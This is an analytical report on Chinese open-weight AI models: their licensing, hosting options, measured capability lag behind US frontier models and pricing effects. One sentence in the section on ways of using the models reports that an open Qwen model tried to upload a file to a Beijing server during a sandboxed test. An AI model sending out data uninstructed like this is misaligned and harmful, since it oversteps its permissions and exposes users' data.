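# Chinese open-weight AI models: their effect on US frontier prices and the risk of restrictions on their use

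## Open-weight models, who makes them and how they are sold

Several Chinese companies, the best known being DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, publish advanced AI language models as files that anyone can download. Their main American competitors, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep their strongest models on servers they control and sell access to them, usually at much higher prices. An American business can therefore choose between a leading American model and a cheaper, somewhat weaker Chinese one, and that choice may limit what the American companies can charge.

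Economists call a seller's ability to hold its price above its cost without losing so many customers that it earns less "pricing power". A rival product is a competitive constraint if its availability lowers the price a seller can profitably charge. Whether Chinese models constrain American prices depends a good deal on what their developers publish and who sells it. The same is true of what would happen if those developers stopped publishing or if governments restricted the use of their models.

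### Weights, tokens and the meaning of "open"

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters, and a comparatively short program that applies them to text. Training adjusts the numbers until the model predicts text well, and the final values are called the weights. The weights contain what the model has learned, so anyone with the weight file and enough computing power can run the model. Running a trained model is called inference.

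Models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Sellers charge a token price per million tokens that a model reads or writes. Alibaba charges $1.50 per million tokens read and $4.50 per million written for its newest flagship. Buyers have more use for the cost per finished task, which is the total spent on tokens, including failed attempts, divided by the number of tasks completed. A model with a low token price can still have a high cost per finished task if it fails often or produces a lot of text.

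Size also affects cost. Most large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network runs for each token. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but activates only about 50 billion per token, according to *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (Leung, 2026). The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs, and the number active largely determines how much calculation each token takes. Developers often put both figures in the name, as in Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active.

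Customers can reach a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a licensed cloud provider. An open-weight model's trained parameters are published, so others can download, run and adapt it, though its training data and code may stay private. Open-source software, as programmers normally understand the term, comes with the code from which it was built, so outsiders can read and rebuild it. With only a model's weights, they can use and alter the model but cannot rebuild it or check what text it was trained on. Many reports use "open source" and "open weight" interchangeably, and *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper People's Daily, states that "open source" in AI mostly means open weights.

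Some developers release more than the model weights. Moonshot released a technical report and key parts of its training infrastructure along with Kimi K3, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). The American chipmaker Nvidia publishes most of the training data for its Nemotron models, which is rare. DeepSeek uses the permissive MIT licence, while Moonshot writes its own licences.

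A developer may keep its next model closed, but it cannot recall copies of a model that others have already downloaded, and those copies do not include the filters it applies on its own service. Under the risk framework it published in December 2026, DeepSeek assesses downloadable models separately from its website and API, and tests candidates for open release without service-level safeguards, since other people could run them that way (TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) summarises the policy).

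Anyone with the weights can modify the model or train it further on their own data, producing a derivative model. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, built its Southeast Asian language model on Alibaba's Qwen. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, an account of a Stanford University analysis, reports that 63 percent of new fine-tuned models in September 2025 were based on Chinese models. The figure covers uploads to Hugging Face, the American site where most developers publish weights. A derivative usually carries the name of whoever adapted it, so a buyer may not know that a product is built on a Chinese model. A rule against Chinese models has to specify whether it covers derivatives.

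Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This requires access to the stronger model's service but not its weights, so keeping a model closed does not prevent it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) says that even using a stronger model to grade a weaker one's answers can count as distillation. Anthropic has reported several times that it traced distillation of its models to Chinese labs. scaling01 thinks that some of the Chinese progress comes from distillation but that the extent is unknown, which seems right on the public evidence. American companies also learn from Chinese models. In *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) point out that Nvidia has long relied heavily on DeepSeek's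 models to train Nemotron, and they wonder whether American restrictions on DeepSeek would also cover Nemotron.

### Three ways to use a Chinese model

The simplest way to use a Chinese model is to buy access from its developer. DeepSeek, Alibaba and the others sell access through websites, apps and an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model. The Chinese company receives the customer's payment and prompts, including any contracts, source code or personal records in them. Some of the servers may be outside China, but the company that operates the service is still subject to Chinese law. If the developer does not release a model's weights, customers can only use the model this way.

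Inference hosts are companies that run published models on their own servers and sell access to them. American cloud companies and specialist start-ups both host Chinese open-weight models. The host receives the customers' prompts and payments. The Chinese developer receives no data and, under a permissive licence such as MIT, no payment, although a developer that writes its own licence can reserve more for itself. Because many hosts can offer the same weights, they have to compete with one another and with the developer. In October 2026 DeepSeek gave away DeepInfer, the software it uses internally to run its models efficiently. Brand and Lambert expect hosts to adopt it quickly and either pass the savings on to customers as lower prices or keep them as profit.

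Many developers reach these services through OpenRouter, which Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* describes as a major marketplace for hundreds of competing AI systems. OpenRouter's rankings count tokens by model. A highly ranked Chinese model may have run on an American host, so its rank does not show that data or money went to China.

The remaining option is self-hosting, which means running a downloaded model on hardware the user owns or rents. No outside company needs to see the prompts, apart from a cloud provider if the hardware is rented, and the user pays for machines, electricity and engineers. Getting started takes little software. The Hugging Face page for one of DeepSeek's recent models lists a command to install a free inference program and another to start the server. The hardware is a much bigger obstacle. The weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.56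 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page in Dell's model catalogue lists a single compatible platform, a Dell server with Nvidia B300 chips. Few firms will buy such machines to save on token charges alone. Smaller models need far less hardware, and some run on a good laptop.

| Way of using the model | Who runs it | Who receives the prompts | Who gets the money |
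|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The Chinese developer | The Chinese developer | The Chinese developer |
| US inference host or cloud | The American host | The American host | The host; the developer only if its licence provides for it |
| Self-hosting | The user | The user, and the cloud provider if the hardware is rented | Hardware or cloud suppliers |

The table describes where prompts go in normal operation. A model working as an agent with access to files and the internet can also send data out itself, whoever runs it. In October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Self-hosting keeps data in-house only if the user also controls what the model can connect to.

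How easily a firm can move between these options, or from an American model to a Chinese one, depends on its switching cost, the money and time needed to replace one model with another in a working product. Connecting the new model is often the easy part. The commands on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page set up a server that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so software written for OpenAI's API needs few changes. Rewriting prompts, repeating tests and obtaining security approval usually take longer. A firm can also replace a model for only some tasks through routing, which sends each task to the cheapest model expected to complete it, so harder tasks go to a stronger model.

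### The Chinese developers and the American sellers

DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, is the Chinese developer best known abroad and has drawn the most attention from American officials. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing body within the US standards agency NIST, has tested DeepSeek's models for security weaknesses. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, develops the Qwen family, which ranges from models small enough for a personal computer to ones with 2.4 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes Kimi. Alibaba is a financial backer of Moonshot, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

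Zhipu AI makes the GLM models and uses the name Z.ai abroad (Shen, 2026, *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model*). It is on the Entity List, a US Commerce Department list of foreign organisations to which American goods and technology may not be exported without a licence. The listing limits what Zhipu can obtain from the United States, not whether Americans may use GLM. Other Chinese companies also publish strong models, including MiniMax, Tencent and the phone maker Xiaomi. The Stanford researchers counted more than a dozen such organisations.

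Among American companies, OpenAI sells the GPT models, Anthropic sells Claude and Google sells Gemini. Their best products make up most of the frontier, the most capable models publicly available at a given date. A follower's distance from the frontier is usually expressed as the capability lag, the number of months it takes to match a frontier model's performance. The research group Epoch AI tracks this lag, and its *Open-weight models* page gives an average of four months between open-weight and closed models for the first part of 2026.

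Both American and Chinese companies make open and closed models. OpenAI published open-weight models in August 2025, its first in almost six years. Nvidia publishes Nemotron, and the American start-up Reflection released an open-weight model called Beam in October 2026. Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed.

### From DeepSeek R1 to December 2026

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, according to its own release list. R1 drew worldwide attention, and President Trump called it a wake-up call for the United States. Until then, Llama, from Facebook's owner Meta, had been the usual choice of downloadable model. Chinese models took over that position during 2025, and in September Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded family on Hugging Face. Over the year to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads and American developers for 15.8 percent.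 By July 2026 Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, was citing Hugging Face data that put the Chinese share at 41 percent over the preceding year. Downloads do not measure how much people use a model, but the shift toward Chinese models is clear enough. Baidu also opened its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025, although its chief executive had argued for closed models.

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026 and the finished V4-Pro on 13 August. According to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*, the two largest Chinese models before Kimi K3 were V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and LongCat-2.0, from the delivery company Meituan. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 attracted wide notice in June. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. Between those dates, customers could buy access to K3 but not download it, so a model sold without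 downloadable weights may be closed or may be awaiting their release.

This matters for the newest releases, not all of which are open.

| Model | Developer | Date (2026) | Weights published by early December? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | DeepSeek | 17 October | Yes, under the MIT licence |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Weights reported 5 November | Yes, under Moonshot's own licence |
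| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | 16 November | No |
| GLM-5.4 | Z.ai (Zhipu) | 23 November | Not confirmed |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | Alibaba | Reported 4 December | Yes |
| M4 | MiniMax | Reported 4 December | Not confirmed |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's flagship, is the most important of the open releases. It has the same 2.8 trillion parameters as K3 and is available for independent deployment, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported. Alibaba, by contrast, sells Qwen4-Max only through its own API and apps. Qwen3.8-Max, in August 2026, was the first Max model with public weights, according to a post on the Korean PyTorch developers' forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). On that account, Alibaba opened its top tier once and then returned to its earlier practice, while promising to open smaller Qwen4 models such as Qwen4-35B-A3B. Some coverage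 instead presented the decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed as a break with earlier Qwen flagships.

Zhipu put GLM-5.4 on sale through its Coding Plan subscription, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). Its management expected to launch GLM-5.5 in December with about 3 trillion parameters, roughly four times the size of its existing base model, according to 吕's Yicai report *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* (2026). At an event on 6 December, MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, scored his company's M4 at 50 out of 100, blamed a shortage of computing power, and said a stronger version would be out soon, as Chi and Xu (2026) reported in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*.

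## How far Chinese open-weight models trail the frontier

Estimates made in 2026 of how far Chinese open-weight models trail the frontier range from about two months to about ten. One estimate put DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, two months behind the best American models, while the US government's estimate put it eight months behind. The size of the lag matters for prices because a model that is further behind fails at more of the work that customers pay American companies to do.

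### Months, points and which way to look

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and a model's score is usually the share it solves. A lag in months is the time between the trailing model's release and the release of the earliest frontier model that scored at least as high. A gap in points is the difference between two scores on the same day.

The gap in points and the lag in months can give different impressions. On 17 June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had 51 points on the Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmark results from the testing company Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, according to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026). Claude Fable 5, the top closed model at the time, had 60 points. A much stronger American model would have immediately widened the nine-point gap without changing the 3.4-month lag, since GLM-5.2 would still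 have matched GPT-5.4.

Analysts also have to choose whether to measure the gap backward or forward in time. The backward measure is the age of the frontier model that the best open model now matches, and the forward measure is the time until an open model matches today's frontier. *How far behind are open models?* (2026), from the team that runs the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, separates the two. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 reached several of the same scores on 20 January 2025, 4.3 months later. The backward measure assigns that gap to January 2025, and the forward measure assigns it to September 2024. Only the backward measure can give a current figure, because nobody knows which open model will match the current leader, or when. The forward measure also makes recent gaps look shorter than they are, because a frontier model from a few months ago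 can appear in the data only if an open model matched it quickly.

Published estimates are therefore based on past gaps, and they are a poor guide to how long the current leaders will stay ahead if the frontier has just advanced sharply.

### Estimates from composite indexes

Epoch AI's figure of a four-month average lag comes from its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI puts the average gap on the index at 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because OpenAI took eight and a half months to make that gain.

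The scores of individual models also suggest a longer lag in some cases. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Those models are eight and five months older. The scores are imprecise, however. The confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so it would be hard to tell a four-month lag from a seven-month one on this index.

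The Artificial Analysis index gives the shortest lags. yaroslavvb kept only the open models that had beaten every earlier open model, 23 out of 324, and found the first proprietary model to reach each one's score. The widest gap was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, which matched Claude 3 Opus. The narrowest was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which matched Claude Sonnet 4.6. Since DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax began releasing models in quick succession, the gap has mostly been between 2 and 3.5 months. Scores for 2023 models are noisy because the index uses today's hard tests, on which early models all score near the bottom.

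Nathan Lambert, who helps build the American open models Olmo, distrusts this index as a measure of the gap. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) estimated in February that the lag was about six months and steady, and thought it would most likely be six to nine months in future. He argues that public benchmarks are easier to train for than the abilities customers value, and that the leading American labs have a better idea of what those abilities are. He also objects to averaging, since a good average can hide a very bad result on one test. He expected open models to stay close only in coding, because public code is plentiful and computers can check the answers.

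### Public tests against private ones

If developers train towards public benchmarks, open models should look further behind on private ones, whose questions nobody outside the testing organisation has seen. The WeirdML team examined this with 8 private and 9 public benchmarks and about 110 data points. For each benchmark, the team set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one.

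Open models trailed the frontier by 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on the private ones. The lag on both was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. For Chinese open models alone, the lag was nearly the same at every date back to July 2024.

The method has some weaknesses. Few benchmarks cover every important model, so someone has to judge whether an untested model would have crossed a threshold sooner. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgements, and the team overruled it in some cases, always to keep a data point it had rejected. The first model to cross a threshold has also often been a little lucky. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to cross early by luck and lengthens the measured lag.

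### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The eight-month estimate comes from CAISI, which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published its results on 1 May. CAISI compared the model with three American ones on nine benchmarks in five domains. The scores are percentages, and higher is better.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
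| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimated) |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
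| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| All domains | Estimated Elo | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by between 33 and 39 points on three benchmarks: CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult hacking exercises; PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language; and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that need no specialist knowledge. It came within seven points of GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, which uses real bugs from public code repositories, and on the science and mathematics benchmarks, which resemble written exams.

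CAISI turned these results into a single number with a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed to estimate the ability of exam candidates and the difficulty of exam questions together. In CAISI's version each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ) solves it half the time. CAISI chooses the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, weighting each domain equally and each benchmark equally within its domain. It estimates aggregate ability from 16 benchmarks and 35 models, including older models.

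Under this formula, the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are e^(θ − δ). The ratio of two models' odds on the same task depends only on the difference in their abilities, because the task's difficulty cancels out. CAISI reports ability on an Elo scale, similar to chess ratings, on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds.

GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, so GPT-5.5 solves it about 93 percent of the time. On a harder task that V4 Pro solves 10 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 61 percent of the time. On an easy task that V4 Pro solves 95 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds more than 99 percent of the time, and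 few customers would notice the difference.

Each score has a margin of 28 points either way, so the true odds ratio probably lies between about 11 and 18. That ratio applies to a single task, but the difference across a whole benchmark looks smaller because every benchmark contains tasks that both models solve and tasks that neither does. On ARC-AGI-2, for example, scores of 79 and 46 percent give an odds ratio of only about four.

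CAISI estimated the gap in months by finding an American model of similar ability, GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before V4 Pro. It also drew a trend line for each country through the models that had set a new national record, and the American line led the Chinese one by roughly the same amount. DeepSeek's own technical report suggests a much smaller gap. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper to run than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

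In July CAISI repeated the exercise for GLM-5.2, released on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025. That is a lag of six months, down from eight, but the improvement is less certain than it looks because CAISI had changed the tests in between. The July set left out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done poorly, and added a public benchmark for exploiting software flaws. GLM-5.2 scored 42 on PortBench, no better than V4 Pro's 44.

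### Objections to CAISI's method

Some readers were suspicious of CAISI's evaluation. A commenter in *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, a Hacker News thread from May 2026, noted that two of the largest gaps came from CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench, both built by CAISI. The more charitable of the commenter's two explanations was that DeepSeek had tuned V4 for public tests, so the model did worse on unseen ones. The other was that a US agency had found US models best on benchmarks that only it could run.

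CAISI has a fairly good answer. It chose its benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick them for their results. V4 Pro trailed by about as much on ARC-AGI-2, which belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation, as on CAISI's own tests. CAISI's July assessment lists CTF-Archive as a public benchmark, so others can check that part of the work. An earlier CAISI test, of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, showed the same pattern on outside benchmarks. The model scored 84 percent on GPQA against GPT-5's 87, but 40 percent against 74 on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises.

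But PortBench is still private, so outsiders cannot check its results. CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's score on CTF-Archive-Diamond from a subset of the tasks, using the same statistical model that then produced the overall rating. These are reasons to doubt the exact figure of eight months, but they give little support to the two-month figure, which would be right only if ARC-AGI-2 were misleading as well.

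Lambert's complaint about averages applies to CAISI's Elo too. It gives each AI model a single ability score, which doesn't show that V4 Pro was roughly level with GPT-5.5 at competition mathematics and far behind at rewriting programs. The estimated lag also depends on how much weight each domain gets. Abstract reasoning counted for as much as mathematics, although it had only one current test, ARC-AGI-2, and mathematics had three. Giving more weight to exam questions would have produced a shorter lag from the same data.

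CAISI's scores also differ from those of other testers. Its results on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower, which CAISI attributes to its prompts, its token limits and the software that connects the model to the task. A commenter on the WeirdML analysis compared ARC-AGI-2 results and found that the ARC Prize Foundation's official scores were 85 percent for GPT-5.5 and about 69 for Opus 4.6, against CAISI's 79 and 63. CAISI averages the scores differently, and its method gave both American models lower scores, which does not suggest favouritism towards them.

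One choice in CAISI's July assessment favoured the American models. CAISI switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, which block suspicious requests, to measure the most the models could do. Customers use the models with these safeguards on, so the gap they experience on security work may be smaller than the one CAISI measured.

### Cyber tests by the British and American institutes

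Government testers have published more about Chinese models in cybersecurity than in any other field. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which evaluates advanced models for the British government, estimated the lag in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It gave each model 70 short tasks, from technical novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

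Longer tasks were harder for the Chinese models. UK AISI has built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps in order, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is also seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when it was new.

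UK AISI estimates that open models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months overall, down from 6 to 10 months for those it tested from January to September 2025. It considers the network results weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer networks than tasks, and a model may stall as easily from poor planning as from a lack of hacking skill. The institute made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so its results probably understate their abilities slightly. It also warns that the narrower lag does not show whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

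*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives an early indication of the gap in cyber capabilities, based on tests that the two institutes ran jointly in July. On The Last Ones, a 32-step test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most cyber-capable American models reached step 28.5. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models had completed them in six and seven.

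The institutes also used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports scores of 32.2 percent for Kimi K3, 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2 percent for the leading American models. The American models reached the benchmark's highest level, running code of the attacker's choice, on an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 reached it on none. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability has a wide margin of error because it comes from this benchmark alone.

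On ExploitBench, a moderate lag in months goes with a large gap in points. In CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, dated early July, GPT-5.5 scored 41 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 38. Kimi K3's 32 percent was not far below those scores, but by the time of the joint test the leading American models averaged 76 percent. The set-ups were not identical, since GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent in the first test and 24 in the second, but a three-point difference cannot account for the rise in the leading models' scores.

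### Why the estimates differ

Several testers have measured the same two Chinese models, so their methods can be compared directly. The table shows how many months each model lags behind an American model with the same score.

| Source of the estimate | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own benchmarks | about 2 | about 2 or less (coding only) |
| Artificial Analysis index, calculated by yaroslavvb | 2.2 | 3.4 |
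| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 | 4 |
| UK AISI, simulated network | more than 7 | just under 7 |
| CAISI, all domains | about 8 | about 6 |

The lag grows as the tests become longer and less public. Test contamination probably explains a good part of this. A model trained on a benchmark's questions and answers can repeat them, and developers who check progress against a benchmark tend to improve their models on that benchmark in particular. The WeirdML team suspects that open-model developers do some of both. CAISI's two software tests suggest the same. GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent to GPT-5.5's 81 on SWE-Bench Verified, whose problems are public, but 42 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 on PortBench, whose problems are not public.

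PortBench also tests a different kind of work from SWE-Bench Verified, so contamination may not fully explain the difference between their results. Rewriting a program takes many steps, and an early mistake can spoil the rest, whereas an exam question takes one answer. A composite index with many exam questions will therefore show a shorter lag than one with more long tasks. The WeirdML analysis could not separate the effect of a benchmark's subject from the effect of keeping it private, because all three of its reasoning benchmarks were private.

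Self-reported scores also shorten the measured lag, because developers can choose which benchmarks to publish and use the prompts and settings that suit their models. The WeirdML team found that about 70 percent of the scores in its data for GSM8K, a school mathematics test, came from developers' technical reports. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, every point at which an open model caught up relied on a self-reported or public score that the team had added by hand. The team therefore trusts benchmarks that a single organisation runs for all models, such as METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete.

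Other errors make Chinese models look worse than they are. The WeirdML team, METR and Epoch AI don't want to send secret test questions to servers in China, so they use inference hosts elsewhere. Epoch AI's data includes versions of Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 run by the American hosts Fireworks and Together. A host can make small setup errors that lower a model's score without any obvious sign of trouble. CAISI avoids this problem by downloading the weights and running them on its own cloud servers. It then repeats some of the developer's published tests to check that the model works properly. For GLM-5.2, it used a compressed version of the weights because Z.ai appears to serve that version to customers.

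Leaks can favour closed models too. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and has access to most of them. The ARC Prize Foundation sends its semi-private puzzles to the developers' own services when it tests closed models, but to outside hosts when it tests open ones. If either kind of access helped a closed model, that model crossed thresholds too early and the measured lag is too long.

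The errors in each direction do not fully cancel out. CAISI removed the hosting problem and still found a lag of eight months for V4 Pro, so poor hosting cannot explain the difference between public and private tests. The mid-2026 evidence suggests a lag of two to four months on familiar, exam-like tasks and six to eight on long or unfamiliar ones. Nobody has measured the lag in real work, but according to WeirdML it may be longer still, because closed labs have more business customers and learn from how those customers use their models.

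Analysts also disagree on the trend. The Artificial Analysis scores show the lag shrinking from nearly ten months in late 2024 to about three, and UK AISI found a similar but smaller narrowing on cyber tasks. The WeirdML analysis shows the lag growing since January 2025. Part of the disagreement arises because DeepSeek R1 was unusually close to the frontier, which makes the models after it look like a decline.

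### Standings from August to December 2026

Benchmark indexes showed Chinese models closing the gap with US models over the summer and autumn. One much-quoted series, by Bloomberg's research arm, Bloomberg Intelligence, is based on LiveBench, a public leaderboard that regularly replaces its questions. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the best Chinese models trailed by an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, then by 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, when GLM-5.2 ranked first worldwide in agentic coding (programming tasks with many steps). On 9 October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent, another record low. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in the story, but its figure is in line with the earlier trend.

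Artificial Analysis had similar results later that month. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*, reported on 26 October that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 55 on the company's Intelligence Index, ranking fourth in the world and three points behind the best American model. On the company's separate cyber index, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash solved 57 percent of the tasks and came second. The weights of both models were public by early November.

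The US government's CAISI reported on 17 July that GLM-5.2, made by Zhipu (Z.ai), performed at a level similar to GPT-5.2. Zhipu has since released GLM-5.3 in August and GLM-5.4 in November. By Zhipu's own scores, GLM-5.3 beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding software flaws, but did less well than Western models on other security and coding tests, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). In results from Japan's AI Safety Institute dated 30 October, GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Zhipu therefore made real and quick progress on security tasks, but neither result measures how many months it trails the frontier across all kinds of work.

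In a joint report dated 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described the performance of Chinese models as "near-frontier" and attributed much of their apparent progress to distillation from American models.

The three-point gap lasted only until November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) gives the model 65 points, ten more than Kimi K3.1 Pro received in late October. The comparison assumes that Artificial Analysis did not revise its index between the two scores. It has probably revised the index at least once this year, since Claude Fable 5 scored 60 in June and the leading model in October scored only 58. Even so, a single American release seems to have more than reversed the autumn's narrowing in points. The release did not change the lag in months, because Kimi K3.1 Pro still matches the same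 older American models that it matched in October.

Comparisons of products on the market leave out models that American companies do not sell to the general public. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic supplied only to selected organisations in the spring, is one of the few such models that outsiders have tested alongside Chinese ones. In CAISI's July assessment it scored 80 percent on PortBench, against 61 for Opus 4.8 and 42 for GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench it scored 57 percent, against 41 for GPT-5.5 and 21 for GLM-5.2. Epoch AI's data also lists an unreleased "AI co-mathematician" from Google DeepMind, dated May 2026.

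A buyer choosing a supplier today can ignore the models that American labs hold in reserve, since they are not for sale. But those models affect how long a Chinese model stays close to the frontier, because an American lab can restore its lead by releasing a stronger one, provided it has the computing power to serve customers and is satisfied that the model is safe to sell.

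## Token prices and the cost of a finished task

In July 2026 a million output tokens cost $50 on Anthropic's Fable 5, $15 on Moonshot's Kimi K3, $4.40 on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $0.87 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Fortune figures repeated in ChinaTechNews' *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026). Fable's price was 57 times V4 Pro's. By December the gap was much narrower because DeepSeek had raised its prices and Anthropic had lowered Fable's.

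Those are list prices, the rates a seller publishes. A buyer's cost for a finished task also depends on discounts, how many tokens the model uses and how often it fails. The seller spends money on chips, electricity and staff to produce the tokens, and can charge well above that cost or, for a while, below it.

### List prices in late 2026

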